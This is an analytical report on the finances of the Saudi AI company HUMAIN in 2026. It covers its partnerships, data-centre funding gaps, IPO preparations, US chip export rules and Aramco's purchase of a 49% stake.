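A week later, Hancock wrote that HUMAIN had secured more than $15 billion in planned investment at the event. That figure was almost certainly the total for the whole conference. Hancock had described it that way during the event, and so did the Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT), one of the organisers, in *LEAP 2026 Concludes with Nearly $15 Billion in Investments, Agreements* (2026).

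The total is also imprecise. It was "more than $15 billion" on the opening day and "nearly $15 billion" at the end, even though the ministry had announced a further $857 million in between. The largest item on the ministry's closing list is the $5.3 billion Amazon is spending on its ordinary Saudi cloud region, which it first announced in March 2024. TradeArabia also lists the planned $5 billion joint investment that AWS and HUMAIN had announced in May 2025.

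MCIT describes a commitment by Adobe of more than $4 billion, under which over 27 million people in Saudi Arabia would get some of Adobe's software free for a year. That is about $150 a person, so most of the sum may be the retail price of the subscriptions. TradeArabia, however, describes the $4 billion as Adobe's contribution to the Saudi creative economy over the previous 12 months. Neither account involves Adobe paying HUMAIN $4 billion.

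With $1.2 billion from Al Moammar for its own data centres and $800 million from the property technology company NHC Innovation, these items come to more than $16 billion, so the official total must leave something out. HUMAIN's share can't be calculated from the published figures, and the largest sum connected with the company was more than a year old.

HUMAIN itself announced several products. The MiniMax model, HUMAIN M3, was trained on more than one trillion Arabic tokens (words or parts of words). It is open-weights, or downloadable, which helps it spread but makes it harder to charge for. HUMAIN Voice holds spoken conversations in Arabic dialects including Egyptian, Levantine and Maghrebi. Al Majalla's *LEAP 2026* also reported a new computer, the Horizon Ultra, and a further partnership with Qualcomm.

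Businesses that don't want to rent cloud services can buy "AI in a Box", a ready-made system that combines AMD's hardware with HUMAIN's software. HUMAIN is aiming it at companies just starting to use AI, in industries such as oil and gas, finance and manufacturing, according to Arab News' *Humain, AMD Launch ‘AI in a Box’ to expand enterprise AI access* (2026). HUMAIN Enterprise Chat, an office version of its chatbot, attracted more than 30 clients within weeks, according to MCIT's *$857 Million in New Investments Boost Momentum on Day Three* (2026). The ministry did not name the clients or say how many employees used it. HUMAIN also plans to run self-driving trucks with the American company Applied Intuition, and the two expect to have thousands on Saudi roads by 2030.

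On 11 November 2026, Amin said that HUMAIN would introduce a complete AI "stack" in December (Alhamawi, 2026, *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*). It would include an open-weights model with 3 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which would be the largest of its kind in the world. A learning platform, HUMAIN+, would follow in 2027, with lessons for everyone from students to executives.

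HUMAIN says it will own the entire stack and that its engineers will build and operate it in Saudi Arabia. This can't be true of every part, since the chips come from American companies. It is unclear whether HUMAIN trained the large model itself or will only host it. Training a model that large would be a big step for a company that used about 4,000 GPUs for ALLaM.

### Who pays HUMAIN

HUMAIN uses "partner" for customers, suppliers, companies it builds with and companies it invests in. Investors would value these relationships very differently, and several companies fall into more than one group.

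Cohere looks most like an ordinary customer. Its agreement is for at least 50 MW, which Zawya reported it will use to develop its next models. That is probably more than HUMAIN's cloud has today, but the agreement's value depends on its price and length, which the companies do not seem to have published. Among Saudi public bodies, the Ministry of Commerce already uses HUMAIN's cloud. The agreement MCIT signed during LEAP is much vaguer. It covers AI infrastructure, possible investments and "specialized studies", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Communications Ministry, HUMAIN Sign Agreement to Strengthen Kingdom’s AI Infrastructure* (2026), and does not appear to commit MCIT to buying anything.

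Together AI will use HUMAIN's chips to serve its customers, more than a million developers, and will give HUMAIN part of the revenue. The deal would roughly triple Together AI's capacity. HUMAIN planned to deliver the first 7,000 chips by November 2026 and the rest of the 120,000 in 2027. A new data centre could not have been ready by November, so the first batch would have needed space in an existing one. The deal gives HUMAIN access to far more customers than it could find alone, but a share of revenue is less certain than rent. If Together AI can't sell the capacity, HUMAIN earns less while its costs stay much the same.

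Together AI expects the partnership to bring in more than $5 billion in "gross annualized revenue" in its first year. Annualised revenue is usually the revenue from a short period, such as a month, scaled up to a full year, so the partners could reach $5 billion on this measure without earning that much in any one year. "Gross" suggests that the figure is calculated before the two companies divide the money. To reach $5 billion, they would have to earn about $41,700 a year from each of the 120,000 chips, or about $4.75 for every hour of the year. Any idle time or fall in rental prices would reduce the total.

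AWS is a supplier, a joint investor and a sales channel. It will offer ALLaM through Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, and sell HUMAIN's data software on its online marketplace. Its data centre plans with HUMAIN for the next few years have become more modest. In November 2025 Amazon announced that AWS and HUMAIN would install up to 150,000 AI chips in their Riyadh AI Zone. By the ratios used above, 150,000 chips would need more than 300 MW, but AWS now promises up to 50 MW by 2028. Some of the chips will be Amazon's own Trainium chips, which may use less power, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The partners may still intend to install the rest after 2028.

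HUMAIN's relationship with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the hardest to assess. *xAI Receives $3B Investment From Saudi Arabia’s HUMAIN* (Bowden, 2026) reports that the two agreed to develop more than 500 MW of data centres in Saudi Arabia and to offer xAI's chatbot, Grok, in the kingdom. At LEAP, xAI said it would begin with 50 MW. The site would be xAI's first data centre outside the United States. Having a well-known tenant could help HUMAIN attract others.

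Argaam's *HUMAIN invests $3B in xAI, converts stake into SpaceX shares* (2026) reported in February that HUMAIN had invested $3 billion in xAI. That was 15% of a $20 billion funding round, and enough to build about 250 MW of data centres at the industry's usual cost. SpaceX was taking over xAI at the time, so HUMAIN's stake became SpaceX shares. HUMAIN does not seem to have published how many shares it received or what they are worth now.

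The investment weakens xAI's value as evidence of demand. If xAI pays rent to HUMAIN, some of that rent could in effect be HUMAIN's own money returning to it. Fortune (2026) pointed out a similar circular flow of money at Tesla, Musk's car company, which invested $2 billion in xAI after selling it $430 million of batteries and related equipment in 2025. The data centre could still be worthwhile, and xAI clearly needs computing power. But an investor would want HUMAIN's accounts to show income from companies it owns shares in separately, and to keep any gain on the SpaceX shares apart from the profits of its own business.

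HUMAIN has smaller relationships of the same kind. In February 2026 it bought a controlling stake in ai.io, a London company whose software analyses athletes' movements from video, and used it to launch a sports division, according to HUMAIN (2026). In August it invested in the Saudi AI company MOZN and agreed to develop business software with it, according to MOZN (2026). Because HUMAIN controls ai.io, it can include ai.io's sales in its own revenue, but not any rent ai.io pays for HUMAIN's computers, which would be a transaction within the group.

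HUMAIN does not appear to have published its revenue, profit or loss for any period. It has released user and client numbers for its chatbots, which show some interest but not how much those users and clients pay.

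## 2026: the search for money beyond the sovereign fund

HUMAIN had only a few megawatts of computing capacity available to customers in 2026, so it could not have paid for gigawatts of data centres out of its earnings. PIF had provided much of HUMAIN's money until then, but was now telling the companies it had founded to rely less on the state.

### PIF's finances in 2026

PIF managed just over $900 billion at the end of 2025, up from about $530 billion in 2021 and $150 billion in 2015, according to Arab News' *Public Investment Fund revenue rises 9% to $120bn* (2026). Its profit more than doubled in 2025. Arab News' *PIF assets rise 5% to $1.21tn, net profit more than doubles* (2026) gives a higher figure for its assets, $1.21 trillion, which probably includes everything owned by the companies PIF controls, even what they bought with borrowed money.

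Most of this wealth is hard to spend on data centres. About three-quarters of the assets PIF manages are in Saudi Arabia, and many of those are unfinished developments or young companies that need money themselves. The Saudi holdings fell by 6% in 2025 to 2.57 trillion riyals ($685 billion), while foreign holdings rose by 12% to 663 billion riyals ($177 billion), according to *How were Saudi PIF's investments distributed at the end of 2025?* in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. The remaining assets are worth roughly $45 billion. Some of that is probably cash, but PIF may already have promised much of the cash to other projects.

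Martin attributed PIF's pressure on its companies to "a cash squeeze and falling returns". PIF's returns have averaged 5.8% a year since 2017. Returns normally include changes in the value of investments as well as income, which may explain how they could fall while profit doubled. In August 2025 PIF disclosed an $8 billion writedown on its "giga-projects", the huge property and tourism developments it is building across Saudi Arabia. Hancock reported that the projects' share of PIF's assets fell from 8% to 6%.

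Arab News' *Public Investment Fund* (2026) reports that PIF's strategy for 2026 to 2030 puts more weight on returns, efficient investment and private money, after a decade of founding companies and injecting large sums into them. Davis, the Alvarez & Marsal adviser, told Hancock that PIF had been explicit that its companies must "reduce their draw on the sovereign". He saw HUMAIN's planned IPO as a matter of funding discipline as much as a way for PIF to turn its investment into cash.

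HUMAIN may be under less pressure than most of these companies because the crown prince chairs it and has made AI a priority. In September 2026 it was still pressing ahead with its plans while many other Saudi projects were cutting back. But the plans are so expensive that HUMAIN would need other investors even with the crown prince's support.

### What 3 GW would cost

In October 2026, HUMAIN invited bids to build a 100 MW data centre in Riyadh, a contract worth an estimated $1 billion, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). At that rate, construction would cost roughly $10 billion per gigawatt.

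The other deal lets HUMAIN borrow up to $293.3 million to buy GPUs for about 25 MW of computing, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). If the loan covers the full price, the chips cost about $11.7 billion per gigawatt.

Together, the building and chips come to about $21.7 billion per gigawatt, or $65 billion for the 3 GW that HUMAIN wants by 2030. HUMAIN's joint venture with AMD points to a similar price. In May 2025 the two companies committed up to $10 billion for 500 MW, or up to $20 billion per gigawatt.

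The cost could well be higher, because lenders often finance only part of a purchase. If the loan covers 70% of the chips' price, the chips would cost $16.8 billion per gigawatt, and the total for 3 GW would be about $80 billion. The construction contract may also leave out land and power connections.

On the other hand, HUMAIN would not have to buy all the chips. Amin has said that hyperscalers supply their own, and if every tenant did so, HUMAIN and its partners would need only about $30 billion for the buildings.

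By early December 2026, HUMAIN had signed funding with published amounts totaling about $3.3 billion. Aramco is contributing $2.6 billion in cash during the year, according to Abdel Azim, and Infra, the state infrastructure lender, has agreed to lend up to $667 million. The total is 5% of $65 billion, or 11% of the cost of the buildings alone, and is enough to build and equip about 150 MW. HUMAIN has more funding than this, since PIF has also put in money and Amin says the company has raised other loans, but those amounts don't appear to be public.

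PIF could in theory pay the whole $65 billion, but that would be about 7% of the assets it manages, more than all its giga-projects now make up. Hancock reported that Alvarez & Marsal estimated data centres across Saudi Arabia will need up to $42 billion by 2030, including $32 billion of debt, if developers build about half of the capacity they have announced. HUMAIN's plan alone would cost more than that, so the consultancy probably left out many of the chips or expects HUMAIN to build much less than 3 GW.

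The estimate also splits the money into about three-quarters debt and one-quarter equity (money from owners, which a company doesn't have to repay). At that ratio, HUMAIN's $65 billion would be roughly $49 billion in debt and $16 billion in equity. Aramco's cash would cover about a sixth of the equity.

### Where the money might come from

The table shows HUMAIN's known sources of outside money in early December 2026. It draws on Abdel Azim, Nexithon Technologies, City AM's *HUMAIN and Infra Announce AI and Digital Financing Framework Agreement* (2026), Ismail's *Goldman Sachs to arrange $5.3bn financing for Humain’s data centers* (2026), Martin's *Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year* (2026), and a Bloomberg report that Al-Eqtisadiah carried as *Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN targets a $2.5 billion fund to build data centres* (2026).

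| Source | Amount | What it would pay for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aramco | $2.6 billion in cash | HUMAIN's growth in general | Signed |
| Infra loans | Up to $667 million | Chips and power connections | Signed |
| Rest of the Infra framework | Up to $533 million | Data centres | Non-binding |
| Loans backed by customer contracts | Not published | Data centres | Partly raised, according to Amin |
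| Blackstone and AirTrunk | About $3 billion | Data centres | Announced |
| Package arranged by Goldman Sachs | At least $5.3 billion | Part of 2 GW | Reported by unnamed sources |
| Data centre fund | $2.5 billion at first | 250 MW | Reported by unnamed sources |

The published amounts add up to about $14.6 billion, less than a quarter of the $65 billion. Even that total may count some money twice, because the Goldman Sachs package could include loans to the data centre fund or to the projects with Blackstone.

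#### The Infra loans

HUMAIN and Infra announced their framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. It set out non-binding terms for up to $1.2 billion in financing to help HUMAIN develop up to 250 MW of capacity. The two also agreed to explore an investment platform that would bring in large Saudi and foreign investors.

HUMAIN and Infra signed the first two loans in Riyadh on 8 November, according to Nexithon Technologies, and Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported them the next day. HUMAIN can draw up to $667 million from the two loans. One provides up to $293.3 million for chips. The other provides up to $373.3 million for substations, transmission lines and grid connections that could eventually serve 1 GW of computing.

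The loans use just over half of the framework's money but pay for chips for only 25 of the 250 MW. At the same price, chips for the other 225 MW would cost about $2.6 billion, five times what is left in the framework. HUMAIN will therefore need other lenders, or tenants who bring their own chips, even for this first 250 MW.

Nexithon Technologies interprets the larger power loan as a bet that grid connections will soon be harder to get than chips. This is plausible, because although the Saudi energy ministry has promised HUMAIN 16 GW of power, Martin reported, HUMAIN can only use it at sites with a substation and a power line. A cautious lender might also prefer to start with the grid, because substations last for decades, whereas chips lose value within a few years and HUMAIN needs American permission to import them.

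Infra is a state body under the National Development Fund. Its loans reduce what HUMAIN needs from PIF, but they don't show that a private lender would accept the same risk.

#### Banks and bonds

Private banks could provide much more. Maccioni reported in May 2026, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, that HUMAIN had picked Goldman Sachs to advise on a financing package worth at least 20 billion riyals ($5.3 billion). The money would help pay for 2 GW of data centres and chips, mostly around Riyadh. But $5.3 billion would cover about a quarter of the cost of building 2 GW of data centres, excluding chips, so the package would have to grow or other investors would have to pay most of the cost.

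An adviser such as Goldman Sachs works out how much a project can borrow, approaches lenders and negotiates the terms. HUMAIN does not seem to have announced a completed financing package since May.

Amin told Martin in September that HUMAIN was already borrowing against its agreements with some of the world's largest technology companies. "All of these offtakes are bankable," he said. In this kind of loan, a customer first signs a long lease for a data centre that HUMAIN has yet to build. A bank then lends most of the construction cost, which HUMAIN repays from the rent. The bank relies largely on the customer's ability to pay, so a young company can borrow far more, and more cheaply, than it could on its own reputation.

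These loans would be better evidence of demand than most of HUMAIN's announcements, because a bank normally reviews the lease before lending. But Amin did not name the customers or the banks, or say how much HUMAIN had borrowed.

HUMAIN does not appear to have sold any bonds. The Saudi government raised $3.25 billion abroad in early September from sukuk, which are bonds structured to comply with Islamic law. It was the government's first foreign debt sale of the war, and investors placed orders for about $16.5 billion, Hancock reported. Foreign investors would probably want a higher interest rate from HUMAIN than from the government, because the company has no oil revenue and has published no accounts.

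#### The $2.5 billion fund

Amin said at the LEAP conference that HUMAIN would set up a data centre fund, but did not give its size. Bloomberg reported on 3 September that it would start at $2.5 billion, according to people who asked not to be named. HUMAIN would raise the money from Saudi and foreign investors, in a mix of debt and equity, to help pay for the 250 MW it is building with Al Moammar.

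The Saudi investment bank BSF Capital would manage the fund. Al-Eqtisadiah reported that the bank could approach investors only after the Capital Market Authority approved the plan, and that approval might take two to three months. Approval could therefore have come in November or early December at the earliest, but none seems to have been announced. HUMAIN, Al Moammar and BSF Capital declined to comment on the report.

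The fund's size suggests that it would pay for buildings, not chips, since $2.5 billion for 250 MW is $10 million per megawatt. Earlier in 2026, HUMAIN hired Al Moammar to design and build a data centre within 12 months for about $501 million, according to Middle East AI News. At $10 million per megawatt, that contract would cover about 50 MW, perhaps a first phase of the project.

HUMAIN also competes for this money with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that has held early talks about raising billions of dollars and might sell a majority stake to American companies. Investors who want to own part of the Gulf's AI industry could choose G42, which for now has easier access to chips.

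The $3 billion partnership with Blackstone's AirTrunk predates the fund, but Martin still listed it among HUMAIN's sources of money in September 2026. The partners do not seem to have said how much of the $3 billion they have spent.

### A separate fund for the buildings

The $2.5 billion fund follows the model Amin described to Scaria and other reporters in October 2025, in which an infrastructure fund helps pay for the data centres. He had sought a similar arrangement since May 2025, when he told the Financial Times that he wanted an American partner to invest in the data centre business, according to PYMNTS.

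In a typical arrangement of this kind, investors put equity into a fund, which borrows the rest from banks and pays a contractor to build the data centre. The fund owns the building and collects the rent. It pays its running costs first, then the banks, and shares what is left among its investors. HUMAIN might find the site and the tenants, manage the building for a fee, and own part of the fund.

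This would spare HUMAIN much of the construction cost, but the effect on its accounts would depend on the contracts. Suppose a fund builds a 250 MW data centre for $2.5 billion, using $1.9 billion of debt and $600 million of equity. The table shows three possible results under the international accounting rules that listed Saudi companies use.

| HUMAIN's position | What its accounts would show |
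|---|---|
| It owns 20% of the fund and does not control it | An investment of $120 million, and a fifth of the fund's profit or loss |
| It controls the fund | The whole $2.5 billion building, all $1.9 billion of debt and all the rent |
| It owns none of the fund but rents the building for 15 years | A debt to the landlord of about $2.3 billion, and a right to use the building |

The last row assumes a rent of $250 million a year and counts as debt the present value of 15 years of that rent, at an interest rate of 7%. HUMAIN would probably need a lease like this to run its own cloud in the building, so the fund would not free it from the cost. The fund would help most with sites that hyperscalers rent directly.

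A fund with its own debt can still be a risk to HUMAIN's shareholders, because banks sometimes ask the developer to promise extra money if construction runs late or a tenant leaves. HUMAIN would have to disclose a large promise like this in the notes to its accounts, but might not have to count it as debt unless a payment became likely.

HUMAIN would still have to pay for the chips in its own cloud. If it spends the $293.3 million from Infra on chips that last five years, its annual costs will include about $59 million in depreciation, plus interest and electricity. The cloud would have to earn more than the total to make a profit.

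The main advantage for a listing would be to ease Davis's worry about going public in the middle of construction. If outside funds paid for the buildings, new shareholders would have less construction left to finance, and HUMAIN could show a profit sooner. The disadvantage is that the funds' investors would receive much of the rent, which is likely to be the business's steadiest income. HUMAIN's new shareholders would depend more on cloud and software revenue, which is harder to predict.

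They would also want to see every contract between HUMAIN and its funds. PIF or Aramco could gain from terms that favoured a fund over HUMAIN, such as a high rent, if either had also invested in that fund.

### Investing in other companies

While HUMAIN looks for money, it also plans to invest in other businesses. Its $10 billion venture capital fund, HUMAIN Ventures, was meant to start backing companies in the United States, Europe and Asia in the summer of 2025, according to PYMNTS. In September 2026 Amin said a fund, possibly a larger one, would launch by the end of the year, with offices in Saudi Arabia, the United States, France and Britain.

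HUMAIN has already made some smaller investments, including a stake in Luma AI, which makes video-generation software. In August 2026 it invested in MOZN, its first investment in a Saudi company and one of the first through HUMAIN Ventures, according to Wamda's *Saudi AI firm MOZN secures strategic investment from HUMAIN* (2026). Wamda's *Arabic.AI secures strategic investment from HUMAIN* (2026) reported that in September HUMAIN invested an undisclosed sum in Arabic.AI, a translation and document software company founded in the UAE.

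Companies that want money from the new fund will have to do some of their computing in Saudi data centres or bring staff to the kingdom. Mohammed Soliman, an analyst at the advisory firm McLarty Associates, described the plan to Hancock as "industrial policy in a venture wrapper". "We don't do passive investments, that will never happen," Amin told Martin. He said HUMAIN's data centres were about 30% cheaper for customers than those elsewhere, so some start-ups might have chosen them anyway.

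The condition would help fill HUMAIN's data centres, but it would also make the company's sales figures harder to trust. As with xAI, some of the revenue could be money that HUMAIN itself had invested in the customer, and a $10 billion fund could repeat that problem with dozens of customers.

HUMAIN Limitless, a separate vehicle, would invest in and support AI companies in Saudi Arabia. Amin does not seem to have said how large it would be. According to Hancock, Saudi start-ups of all kinds raised only $10.25 million in August 2026, so the vehicle would not need much money to make a difference.

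The venture fund matters far more to HUMAIN's finances. At the prices above, $10 billion would build and equip about 460 MW of data centres, and it is three times the signed funding from Aramco and Infra. Amin has not said whose money it would be. Many venture funds invest mainly outsiders' money and charge them a fee. If this fund did the same, it might cost HUMAIN little, but if HUMAIN had to provide most of the $10 billion, it would have less money for its data centres.

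HUMAIN's $3 billion investment in xAI was more than Aramco is contributing in cash. Amin called the investment "a home run", and SpaceX, whose shares HUMAIN now holds, has since gone public. Martin reported that PIF has disclosed a $26 billion stake in SpaceX, though it is unclear whether that includes HUMAIN's shares. If HUMAIN has made a large profit, it could sell some of its shares to pay for data centres once any restrictions on selling them have ended.

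## September 2026: the hiring post and how it was read

Amin published his post on Saturday 5 September 2026, two days after the LEAP conference closed. Hancock quoted him as looking for "a few exceptional individuals" to help prepare the IPO. *PIF-backed HUMAIN ramps up IPO preparations with new team* (Gad, 2026) quoted him as writing, "This is not a conventional strategy role." He wanted people from the leading management consultancies who understood finance and had experience with IPOs and with explaining a company's strategy to investors.

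Al-Eqtisadiah's *Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN begins recruiting a team to prepare for its IPO* (2026) says the recruits would learn HUMAIN's complicated businesses and accounts, test its strategy, build a convincing case for buying its shares, and write presentations for investors. CairoScene's *HUMAIN Begins Early IPO Preparation for Saudi & Nasdaq Listings* (2026) adds that they would help decide how HUMAIN presents its performance to shareholders.

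HUMAIN could look larger if it reports gross revenue rather than only the part it keeps. For example, the partners expect the "gross annualized revenue" of its project with Together AI to pass $5 billion.

Amin did not give a date, size or exchange for the offering, name any banks, or say how large a stake in the company investors could buy. The Nasdaq listing in some headlines comes from his remarks in October 2025. MENA Startup Digest's *HUMAIN Prepares for Potential Dual Listing in Saudi Arabia and Nasdaq* pointed out that HUMAIN had not said it had begun any official listing process. Press coverage of the post also doesn't mention a decision by PIF or HUMAIN's board to go ahead.

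By advertising for a few consultants on LinkedIn instead of hiring them privately through a recruiter, Amin also told lenders and investors that he still meant to list HUMAIN. He posted in the same week that Bloomberg reported HUMAIN's plan to raise a $2.5 billion data centre fund.

### Why this team comes before the banks

A bank can't value HUMAIN, and a regulator has no prospectus to review, until someone combines the figures from its businesses and prepares a forecast. Deloitte's *Getting the house in order* (2025) warns that many Gulf companies want to list as soon as possible, but an IPO first requires a thorough review of their finances, operations and sales.

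The law firm Winston & Strawn (2026) lists five kinds of adviser for a company considering an IPO: investment bankers, auditors, lawyers, a firm that prepares it to operate as a public company, and an investor relations firm that shapes its story. Amin's team would do much of the work of the last two. CairoScene also expects the team to work on governance and financial reporting. That may be right, but the four tasks involve understanding the accounts, which is a much smaller job than preparing them for an audit.

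The case a company makes to investors affects the price they will pay. Vijay Valecha, chief investment officer at the Dubai brokerage Century Financial, said investors might value an AI company more like an infrastructure business if it has no clear route to profit, according to AGBI's *AI giants Humain and G42 look to raise outside capital* (2026).

Suppose, using invented figures, that HUMAIN had annual revenue of $1 billion and earnings of $400 million before interest, tax and depreciation. Investors who saw it as a landlord might value it at 15 times those earnings, or $6 billion. Investors who saw it as a fast-growing software company might value it at 15 times its revenue, or $15 billion. A gap like that shows why Amin would want people who can explain how much of HUMAIN is software.

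An internal team can also test the strategy before banks arrive, while HUMAIN still has time to fix any weak points. Banks usually earn most of their fee only if the shares sell, so they have a reason to favour going ahead. The team's members would still work for Amin, though, and might hesitate to tell him that his target was unrealistic.

The timing fits that target, since the post came almost 26 months before late October 2028, the earliest date in Amin's window. Arab News cautioned that a listing was not necessarily close. The team's work could be useful well before a listing, because lenders and investors in the data centre fund will want much of the same information.

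### Less money from the state

Davis, the Alvarez & Marsal adviser, saw the IPO as a way to impose funding discipline, and Valecha had a similar view. He told AGBI that outside capital would let Gulf states "multiply deployed capital without proportionally increasing their sovereign exposure". For instance, if private investors matched every dollar from PIF, HUMAIN could build twice as much with the same public money.

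PIF's current shortage of cash is probably the best explanation of why HUMAIN wants outside investors, but it explains the IPO less well because a listing would bring in nothing for at least two years. Loans, the data centre fund and private investors would have to reduce HUMAIN's need for state money before then.

Even the IPO would reduce that need only if HUMAIN sold new shares, and Amin has not said whether it would.

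Davis may be right that most of the spending would still lie ahead in 2029, depending on how fast HUMAIN builds and which target he meant. HUMAIN expects to have 250 MW of capacity in early 2027. When Davis spoke, it was aiming for 1.9 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. The table gives estimates of its capacity in October 2029, when Amin's window ends.

| Pace of construction from early 2027 | Capacity in October 2029 | Share of 1.9 GW | Share of 6 GW |
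|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth to 1.9 GW at the end of 2030 | About 1,400 MW | 74% | 23% |
| 50 MW a quarter, Saudi Compute's estimate of the current pace | About 800 MW | 42% | 13% |

Davis is therefore right about the 2034 target at either pace, but he is right about the 2030 target only if HUMAIN falls well behind schedule. If HUMAIN keeps to its plan, it will have done most of the spending for 2030 by the time it lists.

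Investors who buy during construction also risk owning a smaller share of the company later. Someone with 1% of HUMAIN in 2029 would have 0.8% if the company then issued 25% more shares to pay for more data centres. The new data centres might still make that 0.8% worth more than the original 1%, but the investor would have to trust HUMAIN's forecasts.

### G42 and the American chip rules

Soliman, the McLarty Associates analyst, thought HUMAIN's search for investors was also about access to chips. "Both G42 and Humain want to stay within the American AI ecosystem," he told Hancock. In his view, G42 might accept American majority ownership to keep its access, and HUMAIN was bringing in outside investors to prepare for a similar arrangement.

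In July 2026, the US government issued a rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. It upgraded the UAE's export status but gave two Emirati AI companies only until 6 April 2027 to become American companies or apply again for licence-free chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster identifies the two as G42 and its subsidiary Core42 in *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*.

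Five days after the rule took effect, the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *Wall Street Journal: G42 discusses selling shares to American investors* (2026). Bloomberg published two more reports in early September. The first said that G42 had held exploratory talks about raising billions of dollars. Al Bayan's *G42 considers raising billions of dollars* (2026) noted that G42's investors already included Microsoft, the American investment firm Silver Lake and Abu Dhabi's state fund Mubadala.

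The second report came out on 4 September, the day before Amin's post. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* says that G42 executives had discussed selling a majority stake to American companies, and that another option was to set up a new company in the United States. Bloomberg's sources said G42 had made no final decision, and G42 declined to comment on the talks. As AGBI and TNW describe them, neither plan involved a stock market listing.

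The rule also lets G42 apply again as an Emirati company instead of selling a majority stake. But the US government could refuse, which would be a serious risk for a company building a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi.

In November 2025, HUMAIN and G42 each had approval for up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips or their equivalent, but by September 2026 their positions were quite different.

| | G42 | HUMAIN |
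|---|---|---|
| Licence for advanced chips | Not needed until April 2027 | Needed |
| American shareholders | Microsoft and Silver Lake | None announced |
| Relations with Chinese companies | Removed Huawei equipment for its 2024 deal with Microsoft | Commissioned an Arabic model from MiniMax |
| US oversight of its data centres | Agreed to a system that lets US officials check who uses its chips | Security and reporting conditions on its chip approval |
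| Outside money under discussion | Billions of dollars, possibly for a majority stake | A data centre fund, loans and an IPO |

Soliman's explanation is plausible for private deals with American companies. HUMAIN had been looking for an American partner in its data centre business since 2025, and Amin said one of its chip suppliers might invest. An American shareholder with a seat on the board could reassure Washington about who was using the chips. Microsoft got a board seat at G42 when it invested $1.5 billion in the company.

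An IPO would do much less. If HUMAIN sold 20% of its shares to thousands of investors in Riyadh and New York, Saudi state bodies would still control it. The company would have to publish more about its owners and its dealings with them, which US officials might welcome. But the listing would probably come too late to help it get the licences it needs for the data centres it plans to open in 2027 and 2028.

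Saudi Arabia would also have to negotiate its own change of status first, which HUMAIN can't bring about by selling shares. Even then, HUMAIN might need approval by name. The UAE rule makes it easier for government agencies to buy a wide range of sensitive goods, but government-owned corporations don't automatically get the same treatment.

HUMAIN's next large investor was Aramco, which also weakens Soliman's case. Aramco bought its 49% stake in November 2026, so HUMAIN raised $2.6 billion in cash without moving closer to American ownership. HUMAIN still had good reasons to seek American investors, but it needed money first and could raise it in Saudi Arabia.

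### A profit record in Riyadh

Martin was more doubtful than the analysts about whether HUMAIN could list on time. He wrote that young companies in Riyadh generally have to show a record of profit to list, unless the market regulator grants a waiver. He also noted that Saudi companies were abandoning IPOs because of the war and lower government spending.

The cancelled IPOs matter less for HUMAIN because it hopes to list in late 2028 and can wait for better conditions, although a long slump would hurt it too. Profit is the harder problem, as HUMAIN has not reported a profit for any period and its costs will rise quickly as new sites open.

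Arab News suggested that the years until 2029 would give HUMAIN time to build a longer operating record. Investors would have more accounts to read, but the extra time wouldn't guarantee a profit. If HUMAIN opens new data centres every year, each year's accounts will include buildings and chips that have only just begun to earn money. It could improve its results by signing tenants before construction, as Amin says it does, or by leaving more of the buildings to outside funds.

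HUMAIN may get a waiver more easily than most young companies, because the regulator is a government body and HUMAIN's chairman is the crown prince and prime minister. But foreign investors might worry that the regulator had been lenient for political reasons, so HUMAIN would still need to show them evidence that the business can make money.

### No further news by December

HUMAIN does not appear to have announced any hires for its IPO team, any banks for the offering or a new listing date by early December 2026. When AGBI asked in September whether it had appointed investment banks or other outside advisers, the company declined to comment. Its later announcements have been about other matters, such as the training programme reported in TradeArabia's *HUMAIN launches new programme to build next-gen AI Talent* (2026).

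Goldman Sachs already advises HUMAIN on debt and knows the company's finances, so it would be a natural candidate to work on the IPO. There is no public sign that HUMAIN has asked it to.

The lack of news is weak evidence of how the work is going, because companies rarely announce hires at this level and often choose their banks months before the public finds out. The first sign of progress may well be a press report that banks are competing to manage the offering.

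## November 2026: Aramco takes 49%

On 1 November 2026, eight weeks after Amin's hiring post, PIF and Aramco announced that Aramco had acquired 49% of HUMAIN through a wholly owned subsidiary. PIF, previously the sole owner, kept 51%. Aramco is contributing about 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion) in cash during 2026, plus AI, computing and digital assets, according to the joint statement that Abdel Azim reproduced.

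### A year of negotiation

The deal began on 28 October 2025, when Aramco and PIF signed a non-binding term sheet outlining its main points. The term sheet described Aramco's future holding only as "a significant minority stake", with no percentage or price, Zawya reported. PIF would keep the majority, and both owners would contribute AI assets and staff. They still had to sign final contracts and obtain regulatory approval.

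Aramco (2025) still called the purchase a "plan" in its third-quarter results, published soon afterwards. Neither company appears to have explained why the deal took another year. A cash purchase can close quickly, but here the two sides also had to agree which machines, contracts and employees would move to HUMAIN and what they were worth, which probably took much of the time.

### The cash and the assets

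Aramco's price for the 49% stake is $2.6 billion in cash plus assets. The cash goes to HUMAIN, not PIF, and HUMAIN can spend it on data centres. The headline of Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026) suggests that $2.6 billion is the full price, but the article correctly describes the money as "cash contributions during 2026".

Since the money goes into the company, HUMAIN presumably issued new shares to Aramco. If PIF had owned 51 shares, for example, HUMAIN would have issued another 49, and PIF's holding would have fallen from 100% to 51% without PIF selling any.

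Aramco can easily afford the cash. Its free cash flow (what remains after running costs and investment) was $28.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Saudi Aramco's adjusted net income up 9 pct in Q3* (2026). At that rate, Aramco generates $2.6 billion in eight or nine days. Its net profit for the quarter was 35% higher than a year earlier, helped by higher oil prices and the sale of a stake in a Malaysian refining company, according to Business Standard's *Saudi Aramco Q3 net profit rises 35% on higher oil prices* (2026).

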